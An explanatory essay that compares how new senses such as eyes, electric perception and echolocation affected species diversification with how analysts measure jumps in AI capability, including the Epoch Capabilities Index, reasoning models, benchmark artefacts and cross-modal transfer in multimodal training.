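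### How eyes evolved in stages

Parker's theory depends on vision having arrived suddenly. In *The evolution of eyes and visually guided behaviour*, the biologist Dan-Eric Nilsson (2009) describes a more gradual process, which he divides into four innovations. He argues that natural selection could favour each one only if the animal acted on the extra information. He calls each link between a piece of information and a response a "sensory task".

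The first innovation was an efficient light-sensitive pigment. A pigment molecule changes shape when it absorbs light and must change back before it can respond again, so animals needed a quick way to reset it. Even a cell that could not tell where light came from could set a daily clock, measure depth in water or warn of harmful ultraviolet light.

The second innovation was a dark pigment that shaded one side of the cell. The animal could now compare the brightness in different directions by turning its body, and swim towards or away from the light. Several such cells pointing in different directions can form a crude image without any turning, but each must have a narrow field of view, which lets in very little light. If a cell's field shrinks from 180 degrees, a whole hemisphere, to 25 degrees, it covers 1 − cos(12.5°), or about 0.024, of the hemisphere. It therefore receives about 1/42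 of the light, which is the reduction Nilsson gives.

Animals made up for this loss with the third innovation, folding the membrane that holds the pigment into many layers. Each double layer absorbs at most 0.1% of the light, but the roughly 1,300 in a human rod cell can together absorb up to about 73% (1 − 0.999^1300). According to Nilsson, folding makes a cell 100 to 1,000 times as sensitive, enough to narrow its field of view to about 10 degrees at best. An animal with such eyes can steer around rocks, but it can't see well enough to chase prey or recognise a mate.

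The fourth innovation, the lens, made those tasks possible. A lens focuses light from its whole area onto the cells behind it. That area can be up to 100 million times that of a single cell.

Parker's predator would have needed something close to this last stage. The earlier stages were useful too, and some of the parts are very old. *On the origins of arrestin and rhodopsin* reports that the group that includes jellyfish and corals has two of the proteins used in vision, while sponges have neither. *Neuronal connectome of a sensory-motor circuit for visual navigation* adds a stage to Nilsson's sequence, based on marine worm larvae that steer with what amounts to a two-pixel eye. The paper suggests that the first images any animal saw may have been just a bright area above a dark one.

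Gradual evolution could still have been fast by geological standards. In 1994, Nilsson and Susanne Pelger calculated how long a flat patch of light-sensitive cells would need to become a camera-type eye. Their answer was 364,000 generations, or less than 500,000 years, according to Times Higher Education's *Testing times for tasty morsels*. That would look almost instantaneous in the Cambrian fossil record, which weakens the objection in American Scientist that eyes must have evolved gradually. But the calculation covered only the eye's shape. Vision based on several light-sensitive proteins took 35 to 71 million years to evolve, according to a genetic analysis of arthropods and their relatives described in *Insights into the 400 million-year-old eyes of giant sea scorpions*.

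Eyes also evolved more than once. Quanta Magazine's *Mollusk Eyes Reveal How Future Evolution Depends on the Past* (2024) reports a study of chitons, a group of armoured molluscs. Some chitons have simple eyespots, and others have eyes with lenses made of shell material. Each kind evolved twice, and no lineage evolved both, so eyes evolved four separate times in this one group.

In 2026, Nilsson and other researchers extended the account to vertebrates. They proposed that our ancestors of about 560 million years ago lived mostly buried in the sea floor and had a single light-sensitive patch on top of the head (New York Times, 2026). In their proposal, when some descendants began to swim, hollows on either side of the patch helped them stay upright, and later animals that hunted live prey had better eyes on the sides of the head. Karthik Shekhar, a biologist who did not take part, told the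 Times that "the jury is still out". Fossils complicate the proposal, because vertebrates from 518 million years ago seem to have had two pairs of eyes with lenses.

In this account, vision improved as animals found new ways to move. Nilsson makes the same point about all the senses, arguing that sensors and the organs that respond to them "make sense only in combination". Perhaps the simplest example is in box jellyfish larvae, where a single cell both detects light and steers the larva with a beating hair.

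### Do sighted lineages diversify faster?

In *Vision and the diversification of Phanerozoic marine invertebrates*, Aberhan, Nürnberg and Kiessling (2012) classified more than 17,000 fossil genera of marine invertebrates by whether the animals could see. Across all of them, the share with sight peaked early and then settled at a fairly low level after the Ordovician, the period following the Cambrian. But within groups that contain both sighted and blind genera, the sighted ones had diversified more strongly. This was true of trilobites, snails, echinoderms (the group that includes sea urchins and starfish) and bivalves living on the sea floor. It was also true of scallops and their close relatives among the bivalves.

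Both results can be correct. For example, a sea might contain 40 genera of sighted snails, 40 of blind snails and 120 of corals, which are all blind. The sighted snails double to 80 genera, the blind snails stay at 40, and the corals grow to 280 for unrelated reasons. Among the snails, sight is correlated with growth in the number of genera, but sighted genera still make up 20% of all genera, as they did at the start.

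The comparison within groups is the better test of the effect of sight because the animals are otherwise fairly similar. In that comparison, sighted genera did better than blind ones. Aberhan and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to higher extinction among blind genera. Lower extinction could give sighted lineages a steady advantage over hundreds of millions of years without the burst of evolution that the light switch theory suggests. Eyes also tend to go with particular ways of life, so part of the difference may come from how the animals fed or moved.

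*The Phanerozoic aftermath of the Cambrian information revolution* (2021) compared 14 exceptionally well-preserved Cambrian sites with eight later ones and the living marine animals of Bermuda. It found no strong trend in the share of genera with eyes and organs for detecting chemicals, such as antennae. If sight reliably made lineages multiply faster, we might expect the share with eyes to have risen steadily over 500 million years. Parker points out that more than 95% of living multicellular animals have eyes, but that figure depends heavily on insects, which have many other traits that could explain their success.

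The biologist Alan de Queiroz tested the idea in 1999 by comparing groups with image-forming eyes to sister groups without them, and returned to the subject in 2002. He tentatively found that groups which evolved eyes earlier had reduced the diversification of groups that evolved them later. The first animals to hunt by sight would have had no sighted competitors, and would have taken many of the best opportunities before other groups evolved eyes.

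If this is right, a standard sister-clade test could easily miss the effect. Suppose eyes evolved eight times. The sighted clade is always larger than its sister in the first three cases, but eyes make no difference in the other five. To pass the usual significance threshold, the sighted clade must be larger in at least seven of the eight pairs, so it must be larger by chance in at least four of the last five. The probability of that is 6/32, or about 19%. To test the explanation, biologists would have to date each origin and check whether the advantage shrank over time.

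Changes within an existing sense can also come late. Biologists reported in 2025 that eye size in Antarctic fishes began to evolve faster only late in the group's history. The fishes already had eyes, so this isn't evidence of whether a new sense produces new species.

### Electric fishes

*Brain Evolution Triggers Increased Diversification of Electric Fishes* (Carlson et al., 2011) examines the mormyrids, a family of more than 200 species of African fish. Each species produces brief electric pulses with a characteristic shape from an organ in its tail. The fish use these pulses to sense their surroundings and communicate, and experiments on a few species suggest that they also use them to recognise mates of their own species. If the pulses of two populations become different enough, the fish may stop interbreeding and become separate species.

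This requires fish that can produce different pulses and fish that can tell them apart. The pulse comes from cells with small stalks. In one of the two subfamilies, the Mormyrinae, the stalks can develop in different ways, which allows the pulses to vary more. The other subfamily, the Petrocephalinae, lacks this flexibility.

A region of the midbrain compares when receptors on different parts of the body respond to a pulse. Carlson's team examined this region in 26 species. It was large and had two distinct parts in 16 of them, and was small and undivided in the other ten. The family's closest relative has the undivided version, so the team concluded that the enlarged region evolved twice, once in the ancestor of most Mormyrinae, a group they call clade A, and once in a single species of the other subfamily, *Petrocephalus microphthalmus*.

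The team then tested whether the enlarged region improved perception. In the field, they played fish ten bursts of ten pulses each. When every pulse was the same, the fish gradually stopped reacting. In the experimental version, the ninth burst contained pulses with a slightly different shape. A fish that noticed the change should react more strongly again.

All six clade A species tested showed this ability. So did *Petrocephalus microphthalmus*, the one *Petrocephalus* species with the enlarged region, while three *Petrocephalus* species with the small region showed no evidence of it. This is good evidence that the brain change improved perception, because the ability appeared in both lineages where the region had enlarged. Only 12 fish from the three species with the small region were tested, so the result can't rule out a weaker ability in those species.

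Pulses have also diverged faster in clade A. The team compared 407 recordings and estimated that the timing features of the pulses evolved about 11 times as fast in clade A as in the other mormyrids (a rate of 0.000417, against 0.000037). Other features evolved about twice as fast in clade A, but that difference could easily have been due to chance. Clade A also gained species three to five times as fast as closely related lineages, and this held across a range of assumptions about extinction.

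The lineages that have only one of the two abilities are especially informative:

| Lineage | Enlarged brain region | Flexible pulse-producing cells | Known species |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clade A | Yes | Yes | At least 175 |
| *Myomyrus* | No | Yes | 3 |
| *Petrocephalus microphthalmus* | Yes | No | 1 |
| Other Petrocephalinae | No | No | About 29 |

*P. microphthalmus* can detect fine differences between electric pulses but lacks the cells that would let its own pulses vary as much. *Myomyrus* has those cells, but the brain region that processes pulses is small, which suggests that it can't detect the differences. The team did not test this by playing recorded pulses to *Myomyrus*. Neither lineage has produced many species, and the group with neither ability has more species than these two combined.

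The order of events also fits this explanation. Flexible cells arose with the Mormyrinae as a whole, but this new way of acting did not immediately set off a burst of evolution. The enlarged brain region came later, in clade A, and the burst occurred in that lineage, which could also perceive the varied electric signals those cells made possible.

Still, both abilities occur together only in clade A. A split of 175 species to three between clade A and its sister clade, *Myomyrus*, has a probability of only about 0.017 under the formula for a single pair, but something else about clade A may have caused it. *P. microphthalmus* may have gained its better perception too recently to have split into many species. Carlson and colleagues' title claims that the brain change "triggers" diversification, which is stronger than this evidence allows. Even so, they measured the brains, the perception,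 the signals and the rate of species formation, whereas researchers studying most other key innovations have to assume at least one of the steps between the innovation and the formation of new species.

Better perception could also divide populations of these fish into new species by changing which fish recognised each other as mates, even if the populations did not enter a new habitat or find new food. Carlson and colleagues cite similar suggestions about changes in the inner ears of frogs and the colour vision of cichlids.

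### Flight, echolocation and heat sensing

Powered flight seems the most obvious example of a new way of moving that led to many species. The table compares clades that gained flight or an unusual sense with their nearest living relatives that lack it. The last column gives the chance of a split in species numbers at least this favourable, under the same single-pair formula. Species numbers are approximate.

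| New ability | Species in the clade with it | Species in the nearest living relatives without it | Chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insect flight | Winged insects, 1,000,000 | Silverfish and their kin, 600 | 0.0006 |
| Bird flight | Birds, 11,000 | Crocodilians, 25 | 0.002 |
| Bat flight | Bats, 1,400 | Carnivores, hoofed mammals, whales and pangolins, 700 | 0.33 |
| Echolocation | Toothed whales, 75 | Baleen whales, 15 | 0.17 |
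| Echolocation | Horseshoe bats and their kin, 220 | Fruit bats, 200 | 0.48 |
| Heat sensing | Pit vipers, 200 | Fea's vipers, 2 | 0.01 |

Winged insects have by far the most lopsided split, but wings alone don't explain it. Mayflies and dragonflies, which branched off early, also have wings but total only about 10,000 species. About four-fifths of known insect species belong to groups such as beetles, flies and moths, whose young go through complete metamorphosis, as when a caterpillar becomes a moth. Insects were flying by about 325 million years ago, and much of their present diversity comes from lineages that later evolved complete metamorphosis and other traits. Flight may have been necessary for that diversity but not sufficient.

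Birds had begun to fly by about 150 million years ago, but most of the main branches of living birds diversified around or after the mass extinction of 66 million years ago. The delay lasted more than 80 million years and ended when many competitors died out. The comparison with crocodilians is also a poor test of flight's effect, because the two lineages separated roughly 250 million years ago and the flightless dinosaurs that would make a closer comparison are extinct. Feathers and warm blood could also explain some of the difference.

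Bats have only about twice as many species as the group usually considered their closest relatives, and chance alone would give bats at least that large a share of the species about a third of the time. The oldest well-preserved bat skeletons, from about 52 million years ago, already have wings, so the fossils don't show how soon bats began to diversify after they evolved flight. The inner ear of one of these early bats, *Onychonycteris*, suggests that it could fly but not echolocate, though some researchers dispute this because of the shape of its throat bones.

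Echolocation, in which an animal calls and listens for the echoes, combines perception with action. The two comparisons in the table give little reason to think it speeds up species formation. Toothed whales have more species than baleen whales, but not by enough to rule out chance. Horseshoe bats and their relatives have about as many species as fruit bats, nearly all of which lack echolocation. Some biologists think the ancestors of fruit bats echolocated and lost the ability. In that case, the second comparison measures the effect of losing echolocation, which may differ from the effect of gaining it.

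Heat-sensing pits let some snakes detect warm prey in the dark. Pit vipers, which include rattlesnakes, have far more species than their nearest relatives, which lack pits. But they are also the only vipers that reached the Americas, which gave them two continents to spread into. Pythons evolved heat-sensing pits separately and have only about 40 species. The pits may have helped pit vipers diversify, but we can't tell from these numbers how much was due to the new sense and how much to the new territory.

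## How can a jump in AI capability be told from steady progress?

Biologists can compare a lineage that gained a new sense with its closest relatives that did not. Developers rarely build two models that differ in only one modality, so people looking for jumps in AI usually compare a new model with the trend set by earlier ones. Whether they find a jump depends heavily on which trend and measure they choose. The clearest recent jump involved no new modality. It came in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. The jump was equivalent to roughly four to eleven months of earlier progress.

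### Counting a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), from a research group that studies the future of AI, measures a discontinuity by how early the progress arrived:

discontinuity in years = (new value − value the old trend predicts) ÷ old rate per year

Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. The trend predicts 610 today. If a new invention reaches 800, the discontinuity is (800 − 610) ÷ 2 = 95 years.

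The group applied this measure to 37 trends in the history of technology, such as the height of buildings and the power of explosives (Grace, 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*). Ten events each clearly added more than a century of progress at the old rate, among them the first nuclear weapons and the first intercontinental missile. Another five each added between ten and a hundred years. A further 48 departed from the best-guess trend by at least ten years, but the earlier record was too unclear for the departure to be remarkable.

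These figures probably overstate how common jumps are, because the researchers chose trends they expected to contain one. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a follow-up covering 50 technologies, estimated that about four would show a jump as large and clear as Grace's ten. One commenter thought even this estimate might be too high.

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, is perhaps the best comparison for a new modality. Ocean liners had been getting slightly faster for about 80 years when Alcock and Brown flew across in 16 hours, at about four times a liner's speed. AI Impacts estimates that the speed of carrying a military payload jumped by the equivalent of 351 years of progress at the earlier rate. Aircraft had been improving since 1903, when the Wright brothers' first aeroplane had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour. The record-holding liner averaged roughly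 that speed in 1909, so the aeroplane would have been only six years ahead of the ships if it could have crossed the ocean, but it could fly only a few hundred feet. Once aircraft had a range of about 1,600 miles, the transatlantic record reflected 16 years of gains in their speed all at once.

Forecasters call this kind of unused ability an overhang. A language model could similarly learn a lot about spreadsheets but keep scoring zero at operating them until a developer let it control a screen.

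Other cases show that the size of a jump depends on the measure. The transatlantic telegraph of 1858 was a jump of 2,085 years for a short message, but it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for messages over about 1,400 words. The curve fitted to earlier progress can matter as much. The *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic curve, which also fits the earlier ships. Some jumps also begin a change in the rate of progress. In 1987 a new superconductor arrived 140 years ahead of trend, and the record temperature then rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41.

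AI Impacts looked for jumps equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. It found none in the ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018. It also found none when AlexNet, the neural network that made deep learning popular, won an image-recognition contest in 2012, but it had only two years of results from which to estimate that trend.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

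A single test is a poor guide to long-run progress in AI, because models soon reach its maximum score. The research organisation Epoch AI therefore combines many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For each model and test, it assumes that

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty, and *α* is the slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

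Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two tests that both have a difficulty of 145.4. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, so a model with a capability of 150 should score 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.21 × 4.6)), or 72%, and a model at 140 should score 25%. WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming, has a slope of 0.08, so the same two models should score 59% and 39%. The same ten-point difference in capability looks like a jump on ARC-AGI, where the scores differ by 47 percentage points, but a modest gain on WeirdML, where they differ by 20.

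A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores. Two models can be compared even if they took different tests, provided other models link those tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. The fit uses no release dates, so the roughly straight line in the paper's plot of capability against time isn't built in.

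Epoch AI's index has arbitrary units, set by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When Epoch launched the index, it found that five points roughly matched a doubling of a model's time horizon. The time horizon is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The evaluator METR measures it, mostly on software tasks.

### The jump that came with reasoning models

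Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest ECI score, 130.0, in June 2024. On 12 September OpenAI released o1-mini, which scored 136.6. According to Epoch AI, the best non-reasoning models had been gaining about 6 points a year. At that rate the record should have risen by 1.4 points in the 84 days between the two releases, to 131.4. o1-mini beat that by about 5.3 points, or about 0.9 years of progress at the earlier rate.

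Epoch's 90% interval for o1-mini runs from 133.0 to 138.0, so the same calculation gives anything from 0.3 to 1.1 years. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet has no interval because it helps to define the scale.) The choice of baseline adds more uncertainty:

| Comparison | Excess (ECI points) | Size of jump (years) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet plus 6 points a year | 5.3 | 0.9 |
| Gap between Epoch's fitted lines for the two kinds of model on 12 September | 4.7 | 0.7 |
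| Claude 3.5 Sonnet plus 11 points a year, the pace of the best non-reasoning models from February 2024 to February 2025 | 4.1 | 0.4 |
| Time until a non-reasoning model, GPT-4.5, beat o1-mini | – | 0.5 |

Even the largest of these jumps would not have stood out clearly at the time. o1-mini fell within the 90% range that Epoch's old trend line gave for the next record-setting model on that date, about 127 to 138. The faster growth that followed is stronger evidence of a change. The best score rose by about 14 points a year, and in June 2026 Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, about 19 points above the old line. The original jump accounts for about 5 of those points and the faster rate for nearly all the rest, so a forecast that included the jump but kept the old slope would still have been far too low within two years.

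This wasn't a discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard, which requires a jump equal to ten years of progress at the old rate. That would be 60 points, three times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The lack of ten-year jumps in chess and image recognition therefore doesn't rule out jumps of a year or two, which could matter a good deal in a field moving this fast.

Reasoning models take in and produce the same kinds of data as their predecessors, but they are trained differently and write more text before answering. A general jump in capability therefore doesn't require a new modality, and anyone who attributes a jump in late 2024 to a new modality has to separate its effect from that of reasoning.

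### Did progress speed up before reasoning models arrived?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a fixed date, on each of four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, a combined mathematics index, and scores on version 2 of WeirdML. It fitted each curve to the earlier data, checked the curve's predictions for the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated this. Testing predictions is fairer than comparing how well the curves fit in hindsight, because a more flexible curve can always bend towards the points used to fit it.

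Progress sped up on three of the four measures. Across those three, two separate lines gave the best predictions, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. There was a one-off jump between the lines, and growth was two to three times as fast on the reasoning line. Several other accelerating curves predicted the scores almost as well. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. Epoch suggests this is because WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions developers have not trained for. WeirdML also had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so a change would have been easy to miss.

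The measures on which progress accelerated mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers. Reinforcement learning works best in such areas, and progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

The timing of the faster trend is in dispute. Ho and colleagues found that it began in about April 2024, five months before o1-mini. Their method also reported an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, in simulated data that had none. A later analysis by Epoch AI dated the change to 8 April 2024, when growth rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. Its 90% interval for the date ran from March 2023 to August 2024, ending just before OpenAI released its first reasoning models.

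Part of this disagreement may arise because the later analysis required its slow and fast lines to meet, so it could not represent a sudden jump. Epoch's separate lines for the two kinds of model are 4.7 points apart on 12 September 2024, and their slopes differ by about 7.8 points a year. Extended backwards, they cross 4.7 ÷ 7.8 = 0.6 years earlier, in February 2024. A jump in September could therefore look like a bend in the spring, even if nothing had changed in the spring.

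The non-reasoning models' scores do suggest that progress sped up, though. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and the best model a year later, Claude 3 Opus, scored 126.5. By February 2025, GPT-4.5 had reached 137.6, a gain of 11 points in about a year. The early scores are very uncertain (the 90% interval for GPT-4 runs from 120.8 to 130.1), so the lack of progress in the first year may be partly noise. Capability may have both started rising faster in early 2024 and jumped that September. Epoch also warns that developers were making several changes over the same few months, including more reinforcement learning and more computing power for each answer, and its analysis can't separate their effects.

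### A jump in hacking ability

A jump can also be confined to one field. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview because it considered the model's hacking ability too dangerous for wide release. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security tests into a cyber version of the ECI. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5).

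Those tests mostly measure exploit development, or turning a known flaw into a working attack. The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. In May, 21 organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 average. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so people were also searching much harder. When Mythos Preview examined curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

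The jump was easy to miss at first because scores were close to the maximum on many of the tests used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5, and some results came from an earlier, weaker version of Mythos. The gap became clear only after testers used harder tests and the version Anthropic had given to outside organisations.

The size of a jump in general capability depends on the baseline. The blogger Zvi, in *Claude Mythos #3*, describes an analysis by Ramez Naam in which Mythos broke the trend of Anthropic's own models but not that of all developers, because earlier Claude models had been behind OpenAI's. A developer that is catching up with its rivals can improve sharply on its own earlier models without moving the frontier much. Ryan Greenblatt has questioned whether Naam's analysis is meaningful.

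### When the test creates the jump

The British government's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, reported "continued improvement" on single hacking challenges but "significant improvement" on simulated attacks with many steps. Simple arithmetic can produce this kind of difference. If a task has *n* steps, the model must get every step right, and each succeeds independently with probability *p*, then the whole task succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. For a task of 20 steps:

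| Success at each step | Success at the whole task |
| --- | --- |
| 80% | 1% |
| 85% | 4% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |

If a task requires 20 correct steps and a model's reliability at each step rises from 80% by five percentage points a year, its success rate on the whole task rises by about 3 points in the first year and 24 in the third. Someone who sees only the whole-task success rate might think a breakthrough had occurred. Real models can sometimes notice and fix their mistakes, which weakens the effect, and one misunderstanding can spoil several steps at once.

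Whether to call this jump an artefact depends on the question being asked. A company that wants its tax return filed needs the whole task done, so for that company the change from 1% to 36% is real. A forecaster should also look at the individual steps, because their steady improvement makes the later rise predictable.

Researchers had a similar argument a few years ago about model size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) listed tasks on which smaller models scored no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. Versions of GPT-3, for example, scored near zero on one set of arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion parameters (the learned numbers inside a model). Wei's team called such abilities emergent because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models.

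Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring caused most of these jumps. A test that accepts only exact answers gives no credit for getting three digits out of four right. When they gave partial credit, arithmetic scores improved smoothly instead of jumping. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed cases in one large collection of tests involved just two scoring methods, both all-or-nothing.

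Wei answered that an almost correct sum is still wrong, so exact marking may be the right measure. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) compared models by their average error in predicting text, rather than by size. On some tasks, models did no better than chance until that error fell below a threshold, and then improved, even when the marking gave partial credit. Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) showed that giving smaller models extra training on a task could reveal an ability early, which let the researchers predict when larger models would acquire it. Marking explains many of these jumps but not all, and some of the rest can be predicted with a better test.

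### Capability has no natural scale

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes the more basic objection that we can use test scores to judge who is probably better, but not by how much. Someone who runs 100 metres in half the time is twice as fast, but someone who gets six questions right when a friend gets four is not 50% better at mathematics.

According to Lewis, the ECI formula avoids this problem only by assumption. For every test, it treats a rise from 27% to 50% as the same gain in capability as a rise from 50% to 73%. Other curves could fit the scores about as well and would space the models differently. Time horizons have the same problem. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. That update added more minutes than all previous AI research combined, but it was a gain of about 1.3 doublings.

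Lewis also has another explanation for the acceleration of 2024. Many new tests appeared that year, mostly of mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, the skills reasoning models are trained for. These tests separate strong models from weak ones about 1.5 times as sharply as older tests. Similarly, METR's shortest tasks come from one collection and most of its longer ones from another, and the time-horizon trend bends near the point where models finish the short ones. If Lewis is right, the ECI and the time horizon don't confirm each other, since the same change in testing could have bent both. The explanation would also fit the straight line on WeirdML, because WeirdML is a single test that separates models less sharply.

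Lewis calls the evidence for this far from conclusive, and WeirdML's straight line fits Epoch's explanation equally well. But the objection weakens the case for the slope change more than the case for the jump. The claim that non-reasoning models took about half a year to overtake o1-mini depends only on which model scored higher, so it doesn't require the units to be equal. It still depends on the mix of tests, and the intervals for o1-mini and GPT-4.5 overlap.

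### How a single index can hide a modality

The ECI summarises the tests that a model has taken. A model that can't process images has no score on picture tests, and the missing scores don't count as zeros. If its successor can process images, it can take those tests, but they will raise its ECI only if it does better on them than its other results predict. A model could therefore handle a much wider range of tasks than its predecessor and have the same ECI.

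Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis to look for patterns that a single number misses. This method finds the weighted combinations of test scores that account for the most variation between models. The largest component accounted for about half the variation and gave every test a positive weight, much like the ECI. The second gave positive weights to tests of operating a computer and doing office work, and negative weights to a video test, a visual physics test and very hard mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" because Anthropic's models scored highest on it.

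This second component was only borderline significant, but it separates an action modality from a perceptual one. A developer could improve a model's use of the screen while neglecting its vision, and the gain and the shortfall could partly cancel in the overall score. The component is also weak evidence against the view that general capability is a single underlying ability. Epoch contrasts that view with another, in which scores rise together only because developers pay to improve everything at once. If this alternative is closer to the truth, training a model in a new modality should improve its other skills less.

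Epoch AI also publishes versions of the index for mathematics, programming and hacking. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that these can show a one-off jump in a field but not whether one field improves faster than another over the long run, because the method scales each version to rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, gives each model four scores instead of one so that the index can also include people. Most people do almost perfectly on some visual puzzles that AI models fail, but do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions. No single scale can rank people and models correctly on both. The researchers named the four axes fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and "legacy QA" (older question-answering tests). By August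 2026 the best models had passed every group of people on science, but human experts still led on fluid intelligence.

The data are sparse for such a complicated model. The researchers had scores for only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and test, and had to assume, for instance, that experts are at least as good as average people at everything. Even with these assumptions, four of their ten runs placed people differently on the agentic axis. The model also has no axis that isolates sight, since fluid intelligence combines a visual physics test with abstract puzzles.

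Their formula also adds the four abilities together, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another. This describes a missing modality poorly, because a text-only model cannot read a photograph however good it is at chemistry. The researchers also tried a version in which a test can require several skills at once, but could not find a stable solution.

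## Does learning to see make an AI model better at other things?

Developers rarely add vision to a model without changing other things too, so researchers have studied its effects with small models that differ mainly in how much text and image data they were trained on. Training on text made these models clearly better with images, but training on images barely changed how well they handled text. Cross-modal transfer, in which training on one modality improves performance in another, therefore seems to go mostly from language to vision.

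### Two ways to add sight

The cheaper way, late fusion, starts with a language model already trained on text. The developer attaches an image encoder, a separate network trained to match pictures with their captions. One widely used encoder, SigLIP 2, turns each picture into 256 vectors. A small connector converts these into the form the language model uses for words. The developer usually trains the connector first, on captioned pictures, without changing the language model's weights. The developer then continues training on questions about images, often updating the language model's weights too.

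Early fusion mixes text and images from the start. Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models this way in *Beyond Language Modeling*. The models learned to predict the next token of text. They were also given pictures blended with random noise, say 30% picture and 70% noise, and learned to predict the change that would recover the picture. The finished models can answer questions about pictures and draw new ones. Most of these runs used a ready-made SigLIP 2 encoder, so the models didn't learn to see entirely from scratch, but the results for text were much the same when the team fed in raw pixels.

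### Pictures barely change a model's language

Tong and colleagues trained one model on 520 billion tokens of text and others on the same amount of text plus 520 billion tokens of visual data. They compared the models by perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 16 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens.

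On held-out web text, the model also trained on video had slightly lower perplexity than the text-only model. The one also trained on captioned images did worst, though not by much. On a second set of text less similar to the training data, every model trained on both text and visual data did slightly worse than the text-only model. Doubling the amount of training by adding visual data therefore barely helped with language modeling.

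The team suspected that the small losses came from the captions, which don't read like ordinary web pages, rather than from the pictures. They measured how much three sets of captions differed from the web text, and the sets that differed more did more harm. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), a later study led by Meta researchers, found a similar pattern. Its models trained on a fixed 50 billion tokens of text, plus up to 200 billion tokens of other data. Language scores fell slightly with more captioned images. When the extra data trained the model to draw images instead, the scores varied slightly with no trend.

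The same study also varied how complicated the images were. Each model trained on 50 billion tokens of text and 50 billion of images, and the researchers compared it with a model trained on the text alone:

| Images in the training mix | Change in perplexity on text (negative is better) |
| --- | --- |
| Plain single-colour backgrounds | −0.211 |
| Random noise | −0.183 |
| Video | +0.052 |
| Natural photographs | +0.075 |

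Similar models in the study reached a perplexity of about 16 after longer training, so even the largest of these changes is little more than 1%. More surprisingly, blank coloured rectangles helped with language, while real-world photographs hurt. Blank rectangles contain no facts about the world, so visual knowledge didn't cause the improvement. The study's explanation is that training on two kinds of data helps a model slightly, but complicated images also compete with text for the model's limited capacity.

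The design of the network mattered more than the pictures. Each layer of these models has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The improvement of 0.211 came from a model with shared attention and separate feed-forward parts for text and images. Blank rectangles made perplexity worse by 0.272 when text and images shared everything, and the effect disappeared when they shared nothing.

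These models are small, using about 1.5 billion parameters for each token. A much larger model may have enough capacity that competition matters less, and the experiments can't rule out a benefit to language that appears only at that scale.

### Language helps models see

In the other direction, training on text improves a model's visual understanding enough to matter. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* held visual data at 50 billion tokens and added 0, 12.5, 33, 75 or 200 billion tokens of text. Performance on every category of visual question improved with each increase in text. The gains were largest for reading text and charts and for questions that combine a picture with outside knowledge, such as science problems.

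There are two reasons to be wary of this result. The questions are written in English, so a model with little training in language may fail because it doesn't understand them. Models trained on more text also had more training in total.

Other results from the study at least partly answer both objections. Text also improved the models' ability to reconstruct noisy images, a task that involved no words, so that gain can't come from understanding the question better. In another set of runs, the researchers fixed the total at one trillion tokens and changed only the mix. Raising the share of text from 10% to 50% cut the share devoted to understanding images from 45% to 25%, yet the average score on visual questions rose from 32.7 to 37.0. Most of that gain came by the time text reached 20% of the mix, where the average was 36.1, before it dipped to 35.0 at 30%. Models seem to need a reasonable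 minimum of text to do well with pictures, but the benefit of adding more is less clear.

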